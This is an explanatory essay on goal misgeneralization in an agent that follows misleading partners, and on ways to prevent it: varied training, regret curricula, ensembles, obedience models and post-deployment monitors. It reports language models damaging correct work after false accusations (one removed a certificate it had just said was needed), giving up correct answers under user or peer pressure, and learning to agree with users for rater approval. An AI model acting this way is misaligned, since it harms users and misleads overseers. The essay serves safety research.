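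In another version, the bot would give a correct demonstration, then stop walking and stay in view. This would help to separate following from misplaced trust. An agent that pursues the correct order should carry on from memory, since the bot gives no wrong advice, and collect eleven or twelve points in the remaining 900 steps. An agent that only follows should wait beside the bot and collect none.

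The same episodes could show whether the social neurons affect behaviour. After the bot had switched to the wrong route, researchers would leave it in view but set these neurons to the values they normally take when no partner is present. If the agent then returned to the correct route, the neurons' response to the bot's presence would have been keeping it on the wrong one.

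## Would training with unreliable partners have prevented it?

The team that built the agents expected that it would. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* proposes training with varied experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. The team hypothesized that this would teach an agent selective social learning, which means deciding what to learn from which partner and when to explore alone, but they reported no experiment on it. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion, but they didn't retrain the agent to test it either.

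The training partners were already unreliable in one sense, since they varied in speed and sometimes disappeared. The agents learned to cope with this because coping earned them points. The hypothesis is that they would learn to cope with partners that are wrong in the same way.

Adding noise to the bots during training would probably have helped little if it only made them clumsy. The trained agent could already follow clumsy bots and still earned points by doing so. An agent can learn when to stop following only if the noise affects which sphere the bot heads for.

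### When does copying pay?

The team cites two sources for the idea of selective social learning. Rendell and colleagues described a tournament between social learning strategies in Science in 2010, and a 2016 review covers how the ability develops in children. Other research on people and simulated learners gives some idea of when copying is worthwhile.

Uncritical copying can be a good strategy. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* simulates agents that start out knowing none of 100 possible behaviours. In each round they can try a new behaviour at random, observe somebody else's, improve one they know, or use one to collect its payoff. According to the paper's subtitle, products that many individuals have improved favour "blind copying, and hyper-credulity". But when these agents observe a behaviour, they also learn something about its payoff, whereas a sphere agent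 has to enter the spheres itself to find out how good its partner's route is.

People seem to do best with a mixture. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* compares individuals working on a complex task in which they could copy one another. Those who nearly always copied and those who nearly always innovated had relatively little success, while the best performers copied the leader some of the time and added ideas of their own. (The comparison is between different people, so flexibility may be partly a sign of skill and not its cause.)

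*It's not who you know* describes an experiment in which children aged three to five could watch an adult solve a new puzzle box or try it themselves, and 75 per cent chose to watch. The older ones tended to choose whichever approach worked for them. This is evidence about when children copy, but it doesn't show whether they would have stopped copying an adult who misled them.

Since the 1980s, researchers have documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority or copying successful people. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that a simple, general mechanism of learning from reward explains key parts of this collection. This is the most encouraging result for the team's hypothesis, because if people can learn whom to copy from the rewards that copying brings, reinforcement learning might teach agents to do the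 same, provided their partners differ in quality.

People and some animals can also judge a potential teacher by its prestige, but the sphere agents had no comparable cue because every avatar looks the same to their sensors.

### Partners with an order of their own

A partner whose objectives differ from the agent's need not be an anti-expert. Suppose a partner in a five-sphere game has picked an order of its own at random and keeps to it. It could pick any of the twelve possible cycles. The scoring rules determine what a faithful follower would earn with each one. (These are calculations from the rules, and the last column assumes 23 entries, the expert bot's approximate pace in a flat world.)

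| Links the partner's route shares with the correct cycle | Number of such routes | Follower's points per lap | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | +5 | 23 |
| Three | 5 | +1 | about 5 |
| Two | 5 | −1 | about −3 |
| None | 1 | −5 | −21 |

For example, suppose the correct order is A-B-C-D-E and the partner's order is A-C-B-D-E. The follower loses a point going from A to C and another going from B to D, but gains a point on each of the other three moves (C to B, D to E, and E to A), for a total of +1 per lap.

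Only the last row shows an anti-expert. The ten routes in the middle are much harder to recognize as bad, because they give both rewards and penalties and never more than two penalties in a row. An agent that had learned to leave its partner after three penalties in a row would drop an anti-expert quickly but follow any of these ten partners until the end of the episode. A good searcher would score about 19 in the same game.

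Training with only experts and anti-experts could also teach the agent a shortcut. If an anti-expert doesn't double back, its route uses all five wrong links, so the five links it never uses make up the correct cycle. An agent could test its partner once, then either copy the route or invert it by taking the links the partner doesn't use. But if the partner's route has three correct links, the inverted route has only two, so the agent would lose points by inverting. The team's suggestion of partners with different objectives is therefore better than adding some anti-experts, as long as the objectives vary.

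### Agents trained with imperfect demonstrators

The closest published experiment is in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which trained agents with demonstrators that were sometimes wrong about the task. The paper tested whether each generation of agents could improve on what the last had learned, and did not test the sphere agent's failure. Edward Hughes, a co-author, had drawn the safety researchers' attention to the sphere agent.

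One of their tasks, Goal Sequence, closely resembles the sphere game. The agent moves around a 7 by 7 grid and sees only the 3 by 3 block of squares in front of it. It has to reach three types of goal in a hidden sequence, gaining a point for each correct goal and losing one for each wrong goal. The sequence doesn't repeat in a cycle. Each episode has four trials of 30 steps, all with the same sequence and goal positions. As in the sphere game, the agent has a memory and receives its reward as an input.

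The demonstrator in training was an "oracle" that could see the whole state of the game. Cook and colleagues corrupted this information by an adjustable amount, so that the oracle still moved purposefully but sometimes towards the wrong goal. They did this to teach the agents that others may be wrong and that they should choose when to learn from them. They also made the oracle visible less and less often. With K trials numbered from 0, the probability of seeing it on any step of trial k was

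p = 1 − k/(K − 1),

which gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 over four trials.

The clearest results come from a simpler task called Memory Sequence, where agents predict the digits of a hidden sequence one at a time. Cook and colleagues trained agents with oracles of different accuracy, then tested how well each generation built on the one before. Agents did worse if their training oracles had been too accurate, even though better demonstrations lead to better results in ordinary imitation learning. Cook and colleagues attribute the worse performance to over-reliance, because an agent with a nearly perfect oracle has little reason to learn to work things out alone. Agents whose oracles had been too random also did worse, because they never properly learned to use what others did.

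The best oracles in Goal Sequence were more accurate than those in Memory Sequence, though still imperfect. Cook and colleagues suggest this is because finding and following another agent is a harder skill, which takes better demonstrations to learn. Even the successful agents usually scored slightly less in the last trial or two, when they were mostly or entirely alone. Cook and colleagues describe these agents as still somewhat over-reliant on demonstrations.

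These results, averaged over ten random seeds, support the first half of the hypothesis. Training with perfect partners seems to make agents too dependent, and training with somewhat worse ones helps. The results don't settle the second half, that agents learn to drop a bad partner. In the Goal Sequence tests, the researchers always chose the best performer of the previous generation as the demonstrator, and no test used a deliberately misleading one.

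The effect of training with noisy oracles also depends on how often they were right. Agents gain a point for each correct goal and lose one for each wrong goal, so following a partner raises the score on average whenever the partner is right more than half the time. Agents could have learned from such partners to rely more on themselves in general, without learning to tell a good partner from a bad one.

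Memory Sequence came closer to requiring such a choice, because agents could watch the whole previous generation at once. But in the version where agents learned within an episode, the researchers sorted the demonstrators by performance, so an agent could learn which position in the list to trust. In another version, agents learned over a whole training run, and the sorting didn't help them. Cook and colleagues say these agents learned by observation which demonstrator was best to imitate, but they don't separately measure how well the agents chose.

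### A little variety was enough in CoinRun

Shah and colleagues did test whether varied training prevents a wrong goal in CoinRun, the game where agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. They first confirmed that result. When they also made the coin invisible to the agent, its average reward hardly changed, so it had evidently been collecting coins only when it happened to run into them.

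Agents trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, including far outside the range they had trained on. Langosco and colleagues had found earlier that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough. In the grid game with apples and shields, lengthening the training episodes from 25 steps to 100 had a similar effect. The longer episodes included periods without monsters, and in the long tests these agents behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps.

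This supports the hypothesis, because the designers didn't have to cover every possible case. A modest amount of variety in training was enough to distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, and the agents generalized to cases they hadn't seen.

The sphere game is harder than CoinRun in two ways. A sphere agent has to infer from a series of rewards that its partner is bad, whereas a CoinRun agent can see where the coin is. The sphere agent then has to search for the correct order, while a CoinRun agent needs no new skill to reach the coin. Training with unreliable partners would have to teach the sphere agent to do both.

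### How many partners should mislead?

A rough calculation comparing three policies illustrates why the right share of bad partners is a compromise. In this calculation, every partner is either an expert or an anti-expert that doesn't double back, and an agent enters 23 spheres in a five-sphere game. The first policy always follows the partner. The second follows but switches to the deduced order after three penalties, and never leaves an expert by mistake. The third ignores the partner and searches perfectly, with an average of 1.8 wrong entries.

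| Share of anti-experts | Always follows | Leaves after three penalties | Searches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 |
| 1% | 22.6 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 18.6 | 22.4 | 19.4 |
| 25% | 12.0 | 21.5 | 19.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 |
| 75% | −10.0 | 18.5 | 19.4 |

If one partner in a hundred misleads, an agent that learns to be selective gains less than half a point per episode, under 2 per cent of its score. The expert bot's score varied by more than that between runs. Such a small gain may not be enough for training to make the agent selective, particularly when selectivity is a difficult new skill. With one bad partner in ten, the gain is nearly four points. The maze experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a similar share of bad partners in two of their three games.

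Too many bad partners create a different problem, because early in training an agent can neither search nor judge its partner. Its realistic choices are to follow everybody or to avoid the spheres and score nothing, as agents trained alone did. If q is the share of anti-experts, following everybody brings

23(1 − q) − 21q = 23 − 44q

points, which is more than zero only while q is below about 52 per cent. Beyond that, an agent would have no reason to learn to follow in the first place. The incentive weakens well before then, and with 25 per cent anti-experts it is already about half of what it was. The agents that had overly random oracles in Cook and colleagues' study may have run into this problem.

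Designers could start with good partners and add bad ones after the agent has learned to follow. The simple run without ADR offers some support for this order, because its agent learned to follow before it learned to search. Bhoopchand and colleagues note that learning to search took further reinforcement learning. Nobody has tried this order with misleading partners, and an agent that had practised following for too long might be slow to change.

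### Choosing training situations by what the agent loses

Instead of fixing the share of bad partners in advance, designers could let the program look for situations in which the agent does badly. Difficulty alone is a poor guide, because an agent also scores badly in a world where nobody could do well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the difference between the best possible score in a situation θ and the score of the agent's policy π:

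G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

V is the expected score, and the maximum is taken over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed mixture of situations. Minimax regret training minimizes the policy's regret on whichever mixture makes that regret largest. In practice, an "adversary" program keeps selecting situations where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them until its regret falls.

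Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this prevents goal misgeneralization if the training works well enough. If a policy can see which situation it is in, then some policy acts optimally in every situation and has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose worst regret is within ε of zero therefore has regret of at most ε in every situation, including all those where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, however rare they were in the original mixture.

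The earlier scores give an estimate of the regret for an agent that always follows its partner. Measured against the expert's 23 points, the regret is 0 with an expert, about 18 with a partner that has three links right, about 26 with one that has two, and 44 with an anti-expert. An adversary would choose anti-experts first. Once the agent could handle them, the adversary would move on to less obviously unreliable partners, so nobody would have to set the share of each kind.

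A sphere agent can't see at the start whether its partner is good, so no policy has zero regret with every partner. This violates one assumption of the proof. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a similar guarantee holds in such cases if it allows for the regret that no single policy can avoid.

They tested the idea in their three maze games, with the share of informative mazes (those where the two goals differ) ranging from 10 per cent down to 1 in 100,000. One method stored the mazes with the highest regret and trained on them repeatedly. Another also made small random changes to the stored mazes. In the game where cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of the mazes to be informative, but every regret-based method succeeded with 1 per cent. The editing method, given exact regret values, succeeded at every share above zero in all three games. When there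 were no informative mazes, it could succeed only if its edits could create some.

Exact values are usually unavailable because they require knowing the best possible score. The estimate used instead was the agent's highest score in a maze minus its recent average. In the game with keys and chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck in the informative mazes, so the estimate made them look unimportant, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

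The same could easily happen in the sphere game. If an agent always follows, its best score alongside an anti-expert might be −15 and its recent average −21. The difference gives an estimated regret of 6, when the true figure is 44. The program has the correct order, so a simple remedy is to run the expert bot in the same world and use its score as the standard. DeepMind's team already recorded that score for its cultural transmission metric.

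A curriculum based on regret would also have favored the episodes in which following the partner hurt the agent most, whereas the team's rule kept following beneficial.

It is uncertain whether this would have worked, because the mazes contained no partners and the maze agents, which could see what they needed at every moment, had no memory from step to step. The experiments show that regret can be used to find rare situations and give them more weight in training, but not that an agent would then learn to judge a partner from its own recent rewards.

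### Partners that nobody thought of

An adversary can only choose from the situations that designers make possible, so it can't find misleading bots if the program contains none and can't create any. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with varied training is that designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before they use the system.

Shah and colleagues' examples from image recognition suggest that people are not very good at anticipating what training should vary. One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Including more pictures of harmless lesions with rulers would have been easy, but somebody had to think of it first. Shah and colleagues also imagine a scheduling assistant that learned its job before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants for a user who now wants video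 calls. To prevent this, its designers would have had to vary a condition that had never changed in their experience.

In the sphere game, a designer who had thought of anti-experts and partners with their own orders could still overlook partners whose quality changes during an episode. If every training partner were right or wrong for a whole episode, an agent could score well by judging its partner during the first lap and never checking again. It would then fail when a bot switched to a wrong route halfway through, much as the original agent did. A partner might also be right in open worlds and wrong in ones with obstacles, or know every link except one. All these partners are easy to script. The CoinRun result gives some hope that agents trained on several kinds would cope with the others, but how far they would generalize has to be tested.

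### Agents that ask for help when they disagree

The main alternative is to plan for situations that are new to the agent. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping many of the policies that fit the training data, rather than just one, and letting a person decide when the policies disagree. One way to do this is to use an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. In the sphere game, the members would all follow an expert. After a few penalties with an anti-expert, some might still follow while others would stop, and this disagreement would serve as a warning even if the designers had not foreseen what was wrong with the partner.

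This depends on the ensemble's members being different. Suppose that each training run has a 5 per cent chance of producing an agent that stops following a bad partner. This figure is invented, because Shah and colleagues tested only one trained agent with an anti-expert. An ensemble of ten would then have only a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one such agent, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 59 agents, and the main training run for a single agent lasted more than 300 hours. If the training method makes every run come out the same way, every member of even a large ensemble would follow the bad partner.

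Shah and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that an ensemble may be too cautious if it acts only when all its members agree. If each member independently made an odd choice at 2 per cent of the spheres, ten members would fail to agree at 18 per cent of them, or about four times per episode, even with a perfectly good partner. With 59 members, the figure would be 70 per cent. A majority vote would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would also overrule an agent that was the only one to have detected the problem. Weighting the members by how plausible each policy seemed before training, as in Bayesian averaging, makes the outcome depend heavily on those initial weights.

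The agent also needs somebody to ask. In the sphere game the only other player is the partner, and the agent failed by deferring to it. Help would have to come from an outside person who knows the order or can at least tell the agent to stop. For cases where designers can't include the informative situations in training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and others on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and decide whether to accept a penalty for asking an expert. The size of the penalty matters a great deal when bad partners are rare. If one partner in a hundred misleads, and asking in time saves all 44 points, then an ensemble that asks needlessly four times in every good episode breaks even only if each question deducts about a tenth of a point.

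## What follows for agents trained alongside people?

DeepMind's agents trained only with bots, and the only human partner in their evaluation was a recording of one team member. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make statistically significant claims about people in general from one player on their own team. They add that people have few reasonable ways to behave differently from one another in a navigation game.

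The recordings were also good demonstrations. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the person's movements as always directed at a goal and close to optimal. They differed slightly from a bot's because the person took a few seconds to settle in and didn't walk exactly the same path on every lap. The team used recordings because it couldn't feasibly measure progress with live players throughout training at the scale it needed. Unlike a recording, a live person might wait for an agent that fell behind, or notice that it would follow anywhere and take advantage of that.

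Every misleading partner in the reported tests was a bot, so any lesson about people is an inference. This agent would probably also follow a recording of a person walking in the wrong order, because it followed the recordings it was given and its sensors don't show whether a bot or a person controls an avatar. Whether other systems would do the same depends largely on whether their training gave them any reason to tell reliable people from unreliable ones.

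### A robot that follows a warehouse worker

Bhoopchand and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that adapts on the spot when a new chef arrives with different skills. If the new person is less reliable than the old one, the effects are easier to count in a warehouse.

Suppose a robot learns to fetch goods by working beside experienced staff. On each trip a worker walks to a shelf, and the robot takes an item from it. A scanner at the packing table gives the robot a point if the item is on the packing list and takes one away if it isn't. The robot can follow the worker without checking, or it can check each shelf against the list and go to the right one when the worker makes a mistake. Suppose also that experienced staff choose the wrong shelf on 1 per cent of trips, and that checking prevents every error but makes each trip 3 per cent longer. (These numbers are invented.) The table gives the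 robot's average points in the time one trip takes without checking.

| Worker | Robot follows | Robot checks |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, wrong on 1 per cent of trips | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New, wrong on 30 per cent of trips | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Reassigned, so that every shelf is wrong for the robot | −1.00 | 0.97 |

With experienced staff, following them earns the robot slightly more than checking, so training would favour following even though the scanner never makes a mistake. Checking earns more only if the staff are wrong on more than about 1.5 per cent of trips. The more reliable the staff are in training, the less the robot gains by learning to check them.

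The reassigned worker may be collecting returned goods correctly, but the robot still has its old task. An impostor would be harder to catch than either the reassigned worker or one who makes mistakes. Someone in a staff jacket could lead the robot to the correct shelves all morning and then walk it, fully loaded, out of the building, and the scanner would record no errors until that last trip.

Training with real people might be less one-sided than the sphere game, because people make mistakes and the robot would meet some unreliable guidance without anyone planning it. It might not meet enough, since rare exceptions weren't always enough in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze games, and a company that wants good training data has good reason to pick its best staff. But checking should be easier to learn, because the robot can read the packing list, whereas the sphere agent couldn't see the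 correct order anywhere.

### When should a robot obey?

A robot that left its partner whenever its score fell would be dangerous too. Suppose the worker leads it away from the shelves because a container of acid has leaked. The robot can't make deliveries and gets no reward, but it should still follow. People need to be able to stop or redirect a machine for reasons its reward doesn't cover, so deference can make the machine safer.

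Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, work out what deference costs and when it is worth the price. In their model, a person gives a robot one order at a time, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. Both want the same result, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action matters. The value of an action a is

θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

where each φ measures a feature, such as how long the action takes, and each θ is the weight that the person gives it. The person makes mistakes, but costly ones are rarer. The probability that they order action a is proportional to

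exp(value of a / β).

A person with a β close to zero almost always orders the best action, and one with a very large β gives orders nearly at random.

An obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights and takes the action that scores best by that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one if it has a correct model of the person and makes the best possible estimate. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. When the person is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more by inferring what they want, but it also needs more orders to learn the weights.

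This result can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If the warehouse robot's model covers distance and weight but not acid, the robot can explain an order to detour only as a mistake, so it will take the short route through the leak. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than obedient ones. Irrelevant extra features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that obeyed blindly.

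Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone, choosing those that make the order most probable, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. With the right features, it should nearly always agree with the order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot that used this check did better than one that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

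A robot does better by following orders than by acting on its own inferences when its model of what people want is too incomplete, and nobody has a complete model. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

Their robot, however, learns what is valuable only from orders and never sees a reward. The sphere agent received a penalty at every wrong sphere, and its partner gave no orders. The argument is therefore a good reason to build a robot that stops when told to, but a much weaker reason to build one that copies a person's route through a long run of penalties. Designers can give a robot a stop command that always works and still have it weigh demonstrations against its own results. Other commands may still need limits. As Milli and colleagues point out, a self-driving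 car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

### Language models that give in to users

Language models already work with many people, so researchers can measure how they respond when a user is wrong. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's mistaken view.

The test most like the sphere game is in Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. They gave language models 365 tasks that involved working with files and online services. In every task the model either inherited correct work or produced it, then received a message that falsely blamed this work for a problem. The model could find evidence in favour of the work but not the facts that would settle whether it was at fault, so the correct response was to leave the work alone and ask for more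 information. Afterwards, a program replayed later events to test whether the work still functioned.

Mao and colleagues ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with language models, and all of them damaged correct work in some runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12.5 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7, Grok 4.5 in 27.3, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1. The work was intact before the accusation in every run, so the baseline for damage is zero. However, this baseline doesn't show whether some models would also have changed the work after a neutral message.

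In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that the site needed the certificate for encrypted connections and that there was no replacement. It removed the certificate anyway, and the encrypted connections failed. Similarly, when the sphere agent's bot switched to a wrong route, the agent followed it even though it had probably just learned the correct one. Mao and colleagues found that much of the damage done by the stronger models came after they had already cited the evidence against the change.

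Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a stricter comparison. They replayed each conversation twice, once with a line in which the user pushes back and once with that line deleted, and counted how much more often the model changed its verdict when the line was there. They tested eleven models on 240 short moral stories. Some of the lines gave an opposing opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering a different one. These are the increases, in percentage points, for four of the models:

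| Model | Fairly confident opposing opinion | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models that moved most under one kind of pressure were often among the steadier ones under the other. Across ten of the models, rankings by how much they moved under each kind were almost unrelated. A developer who tests an agent with only one kind of misleading partner could therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold for another kind.

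These changes aren't necessarily errors, because Huang and Zhang don't treat any verdict on the moral stories as the true one. They also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. One model redid its calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A test that recorded only how often models change their minds would count both.

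*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a test in which the user's message included a wrong answer and a reason for it. Accuracy fell in every configuration, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

### Language models that give in to one another

Language models can also mislead one another. In the usual experiment, a model answers a question alone and then again after seeing several simulated peers' answers. Three recent examples are Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), *LLMs Trust Their Own*; Hussain and Nielbo (2026), *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*; and Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. All three used open-weight models, which anybody can download.

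| Study | Models | Peers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues | 12 | Seven, all giving the same wrong answer | Models switched to it in 13.3% of trials, or 6.7% with step-by-step reasoning |
| Hussain and Nielbo | 23 | Four, all giving the same wrong answer | Models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers in a broad multiple-choice test, 54.8% in hard science questions and 71.0% in short factual questions |
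| Qu and colleagues | 4 small ones | Six, either divided or all giving the same wrong answer | Models gave up 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all were wrong |

Models vary widely around the averages. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its correct answers when its peers were unanimously wrong, but only 4.1 per cent when they were divided. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4 and 10.5 per cent respectively. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between a model's size and how easily it gave in, but models that knew more gave in less on the multiple-choice questions.

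Giving in to a unanimous group isn't always unreasonable. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer A to a question with four options, and thinks that each peer is right 70 per cent of the time. The other three options each start at about 6.7 per cent. If n peers independently choose B, the odds of A against B are

0.8 × 0.1ⁿ to 0.067 × 0.7ⁿ,

because a peer who is wrong chooses any particular wrong option 10 per cent of the time. With one peer, A is still ahead by about 1.7 to 1. With four, B is ahead by about 200 to 1, and a sensible model would switch. But if three of the four peers had only copied the first, they would add no evidence, and the model should keep A. Most of these models received no independent sign that their peers were wrong, whereas the sphere agent received one at nearly every sphere.

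Soffer and colleagues provide better evidence of poor judgment, because they varied only the group that the peers were said to belong to. They told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue". Models switched to the wrong peers' answer in 16.4 per cent of trials when those peers were also in Group Blue, but in only 4.2 per cent when they were in Group Green. The models therefore did choose whom to follow, but they used a meaningless label that had no bearing on who was right.

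Making a model more stubborn also makes it less likely to accept correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often models kept a correct answer when their peers were wrong and how often they accepted a correct answer after getting a question wrong themselves. One published method, which asks the model to reflect before committing to an answer, raised the first rate by 7.9 percentage points and lowered the second by 15.3 on the broad multiple-choice test. Every other method that required an immediate answer had a similar tradeoff.

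Reasoning step by step improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves. On the hard science and factual questions, it had the same trade-off as the other methods. This fits the argument about obedience, that a robot or a model can safely rely less on its partner only if it has something better to rely on.

### When approval is the reward

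The sphere agent never earned a point for following a wrong partner, but a language model might be rewarded for agreeing with a user who is wrong. This would happen if the model's reward came from people's ratings of its answers and the raters liked agreement. That reward would be faulty, and a faulty reward leads to specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization.

A small calculation shows how close the two can be. In this example, the model knows every answer, and the user proposes an answer in each of 1,000 training conversations and is right in 950. In the other 50, raters approve of a reply that corrects the user if they catch the error, and of one that agrees if they miss it.

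| Errors that raters catch, out of 50 | Approvals if the model always agrees | Approvals if it always answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 970 | 980 |
| 20 | 980 | 970 |

When raters catch fewer than half of the errors, agreement earns more reward, and more training on the same ratings should make the model agree more. When they catch 30 of the 50, correct answers earn about 1 per cent more, a difference so small that a model could learn to agree anyway. With no mistaken users in training, both policies would earn the same reward, as conditional and unconditional following did in the sphere game. The finished models could behave identically in all these cases.

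Soffer and colleagues found that their models discounted wrong answers from Group Green and from other families of models, but did not clearly discount those from people. They offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. Training may reward deference to human input, or the models may have treated the unlabelled peers in the baseline as people too, which would explain the result without any special deference.

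A language model can also rely too much on its user even when it isn't rewarded for approval. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an earlier DeepMind language model, ten examples of how to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3. In every example, the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown variables. Gopher then asked a question, such as "What's 6?", even when an expression contained no unknowns. The examples were all correct, but none showed a case where asking was unnecessary. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization.

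A developer can test for a faulty reward directly by taking conversations in which the user is wrong and using the training reward to score two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the agreeing reply scores higher, the reward needs fixing. If the correction scores higher but the finished model still agrees, the next thing to check is how often training included mistaken users. Outsiders who can only talk to the finished model can't make this comparison.

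### Tests with wrong partners

Developers can test whether an agent follows bad guidance before they know why it does. For the warehouse robot, they could run tasks with workers who make mistakes, workers who have moved to another job and people who try to steal goods. They also need to run the same tasks with a reliable worker, because a robot that ignored everybody would do well in a test with only bad partners. They could easily apply Hussain and Nielbo's two measurements to the robot, which are how often it keeps to the right course when its partner is wrong and how often it accepts a correction when its partner is right.

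The number of people matters more than the number of runs. Suppose a developer picks n people at random and none of them manages to mislead the robot. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that the share of people who would mislead it is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With one person, the limit is 95 per cent, which is almost uninformative. Repeating the test with the same person doesn't lower it. Testing with ten people lowers it to 26 per cent, and testing with 60 lowers it to about 5 per cent.

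The partner's reliability should also change in the middle of a task, since a robot may judge a worker once and never check again. Recordings are useful here despite their limits, because the developer can play the same recording up to a certain moment and then continue with either a correct or an incorrect route. Everything before that moment is identical, so the choice of route explains any consistent difference afterwards, much as the deleted line does in Huang and Zhang's comparison. A simple score is the number of wrong shelves the robot visits before it stops following. Switching from a wrong route to a correct one is worth testing too, because new workers improve, and a robot that has stopped following one should be able to start again.

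No set of tests will include every kind of partner, so somebody should keep monitoring agents after deployment. The sphere agent kept following even though it could observe its reward falling. A simple program outside the agent, with access to the same rewards, could have stopped it. In the warehouse, the program might raise an alarm when three of the last ten trips with the same worker have failed. If experienced staff are wrong on 1 per cent of trips, independently, about one in 9,000 sets of ten trips would trigger the alarm. A new worker who is wrong on 30 per cent of trips would trigger it within the first ten trips about 62 per cent of the time, and a reassigned worker would trigger it on the third trip.

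The alarm should pause the robot and call somebody other than the worker it is following. It shouldn't make the robot overrule that worker, who may be leading it away from an acid leak. Mao and colleagues tested something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. Without protection, the models damaged correct work in 41.9 per cent of runs. A written rule requiring new evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2 per cent. A program that blocked destructive actions when the recent record showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence reduced it to 10.8 per cent. The experiment included only false accusations, so it doesn't show how often these measures would stop a model from fixing a real fault.

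This kind of monitor needs a signal that the partner can't control. The impostor in the staff jacket could keep the scanner from detecting a problem until the robot was out of the door. If a language model learned from approval, a user who likes agreement may keep giving it high ratings while its answers get worse, so the monitor would have to check the answers against something else, such as a calculation or a reliable source.
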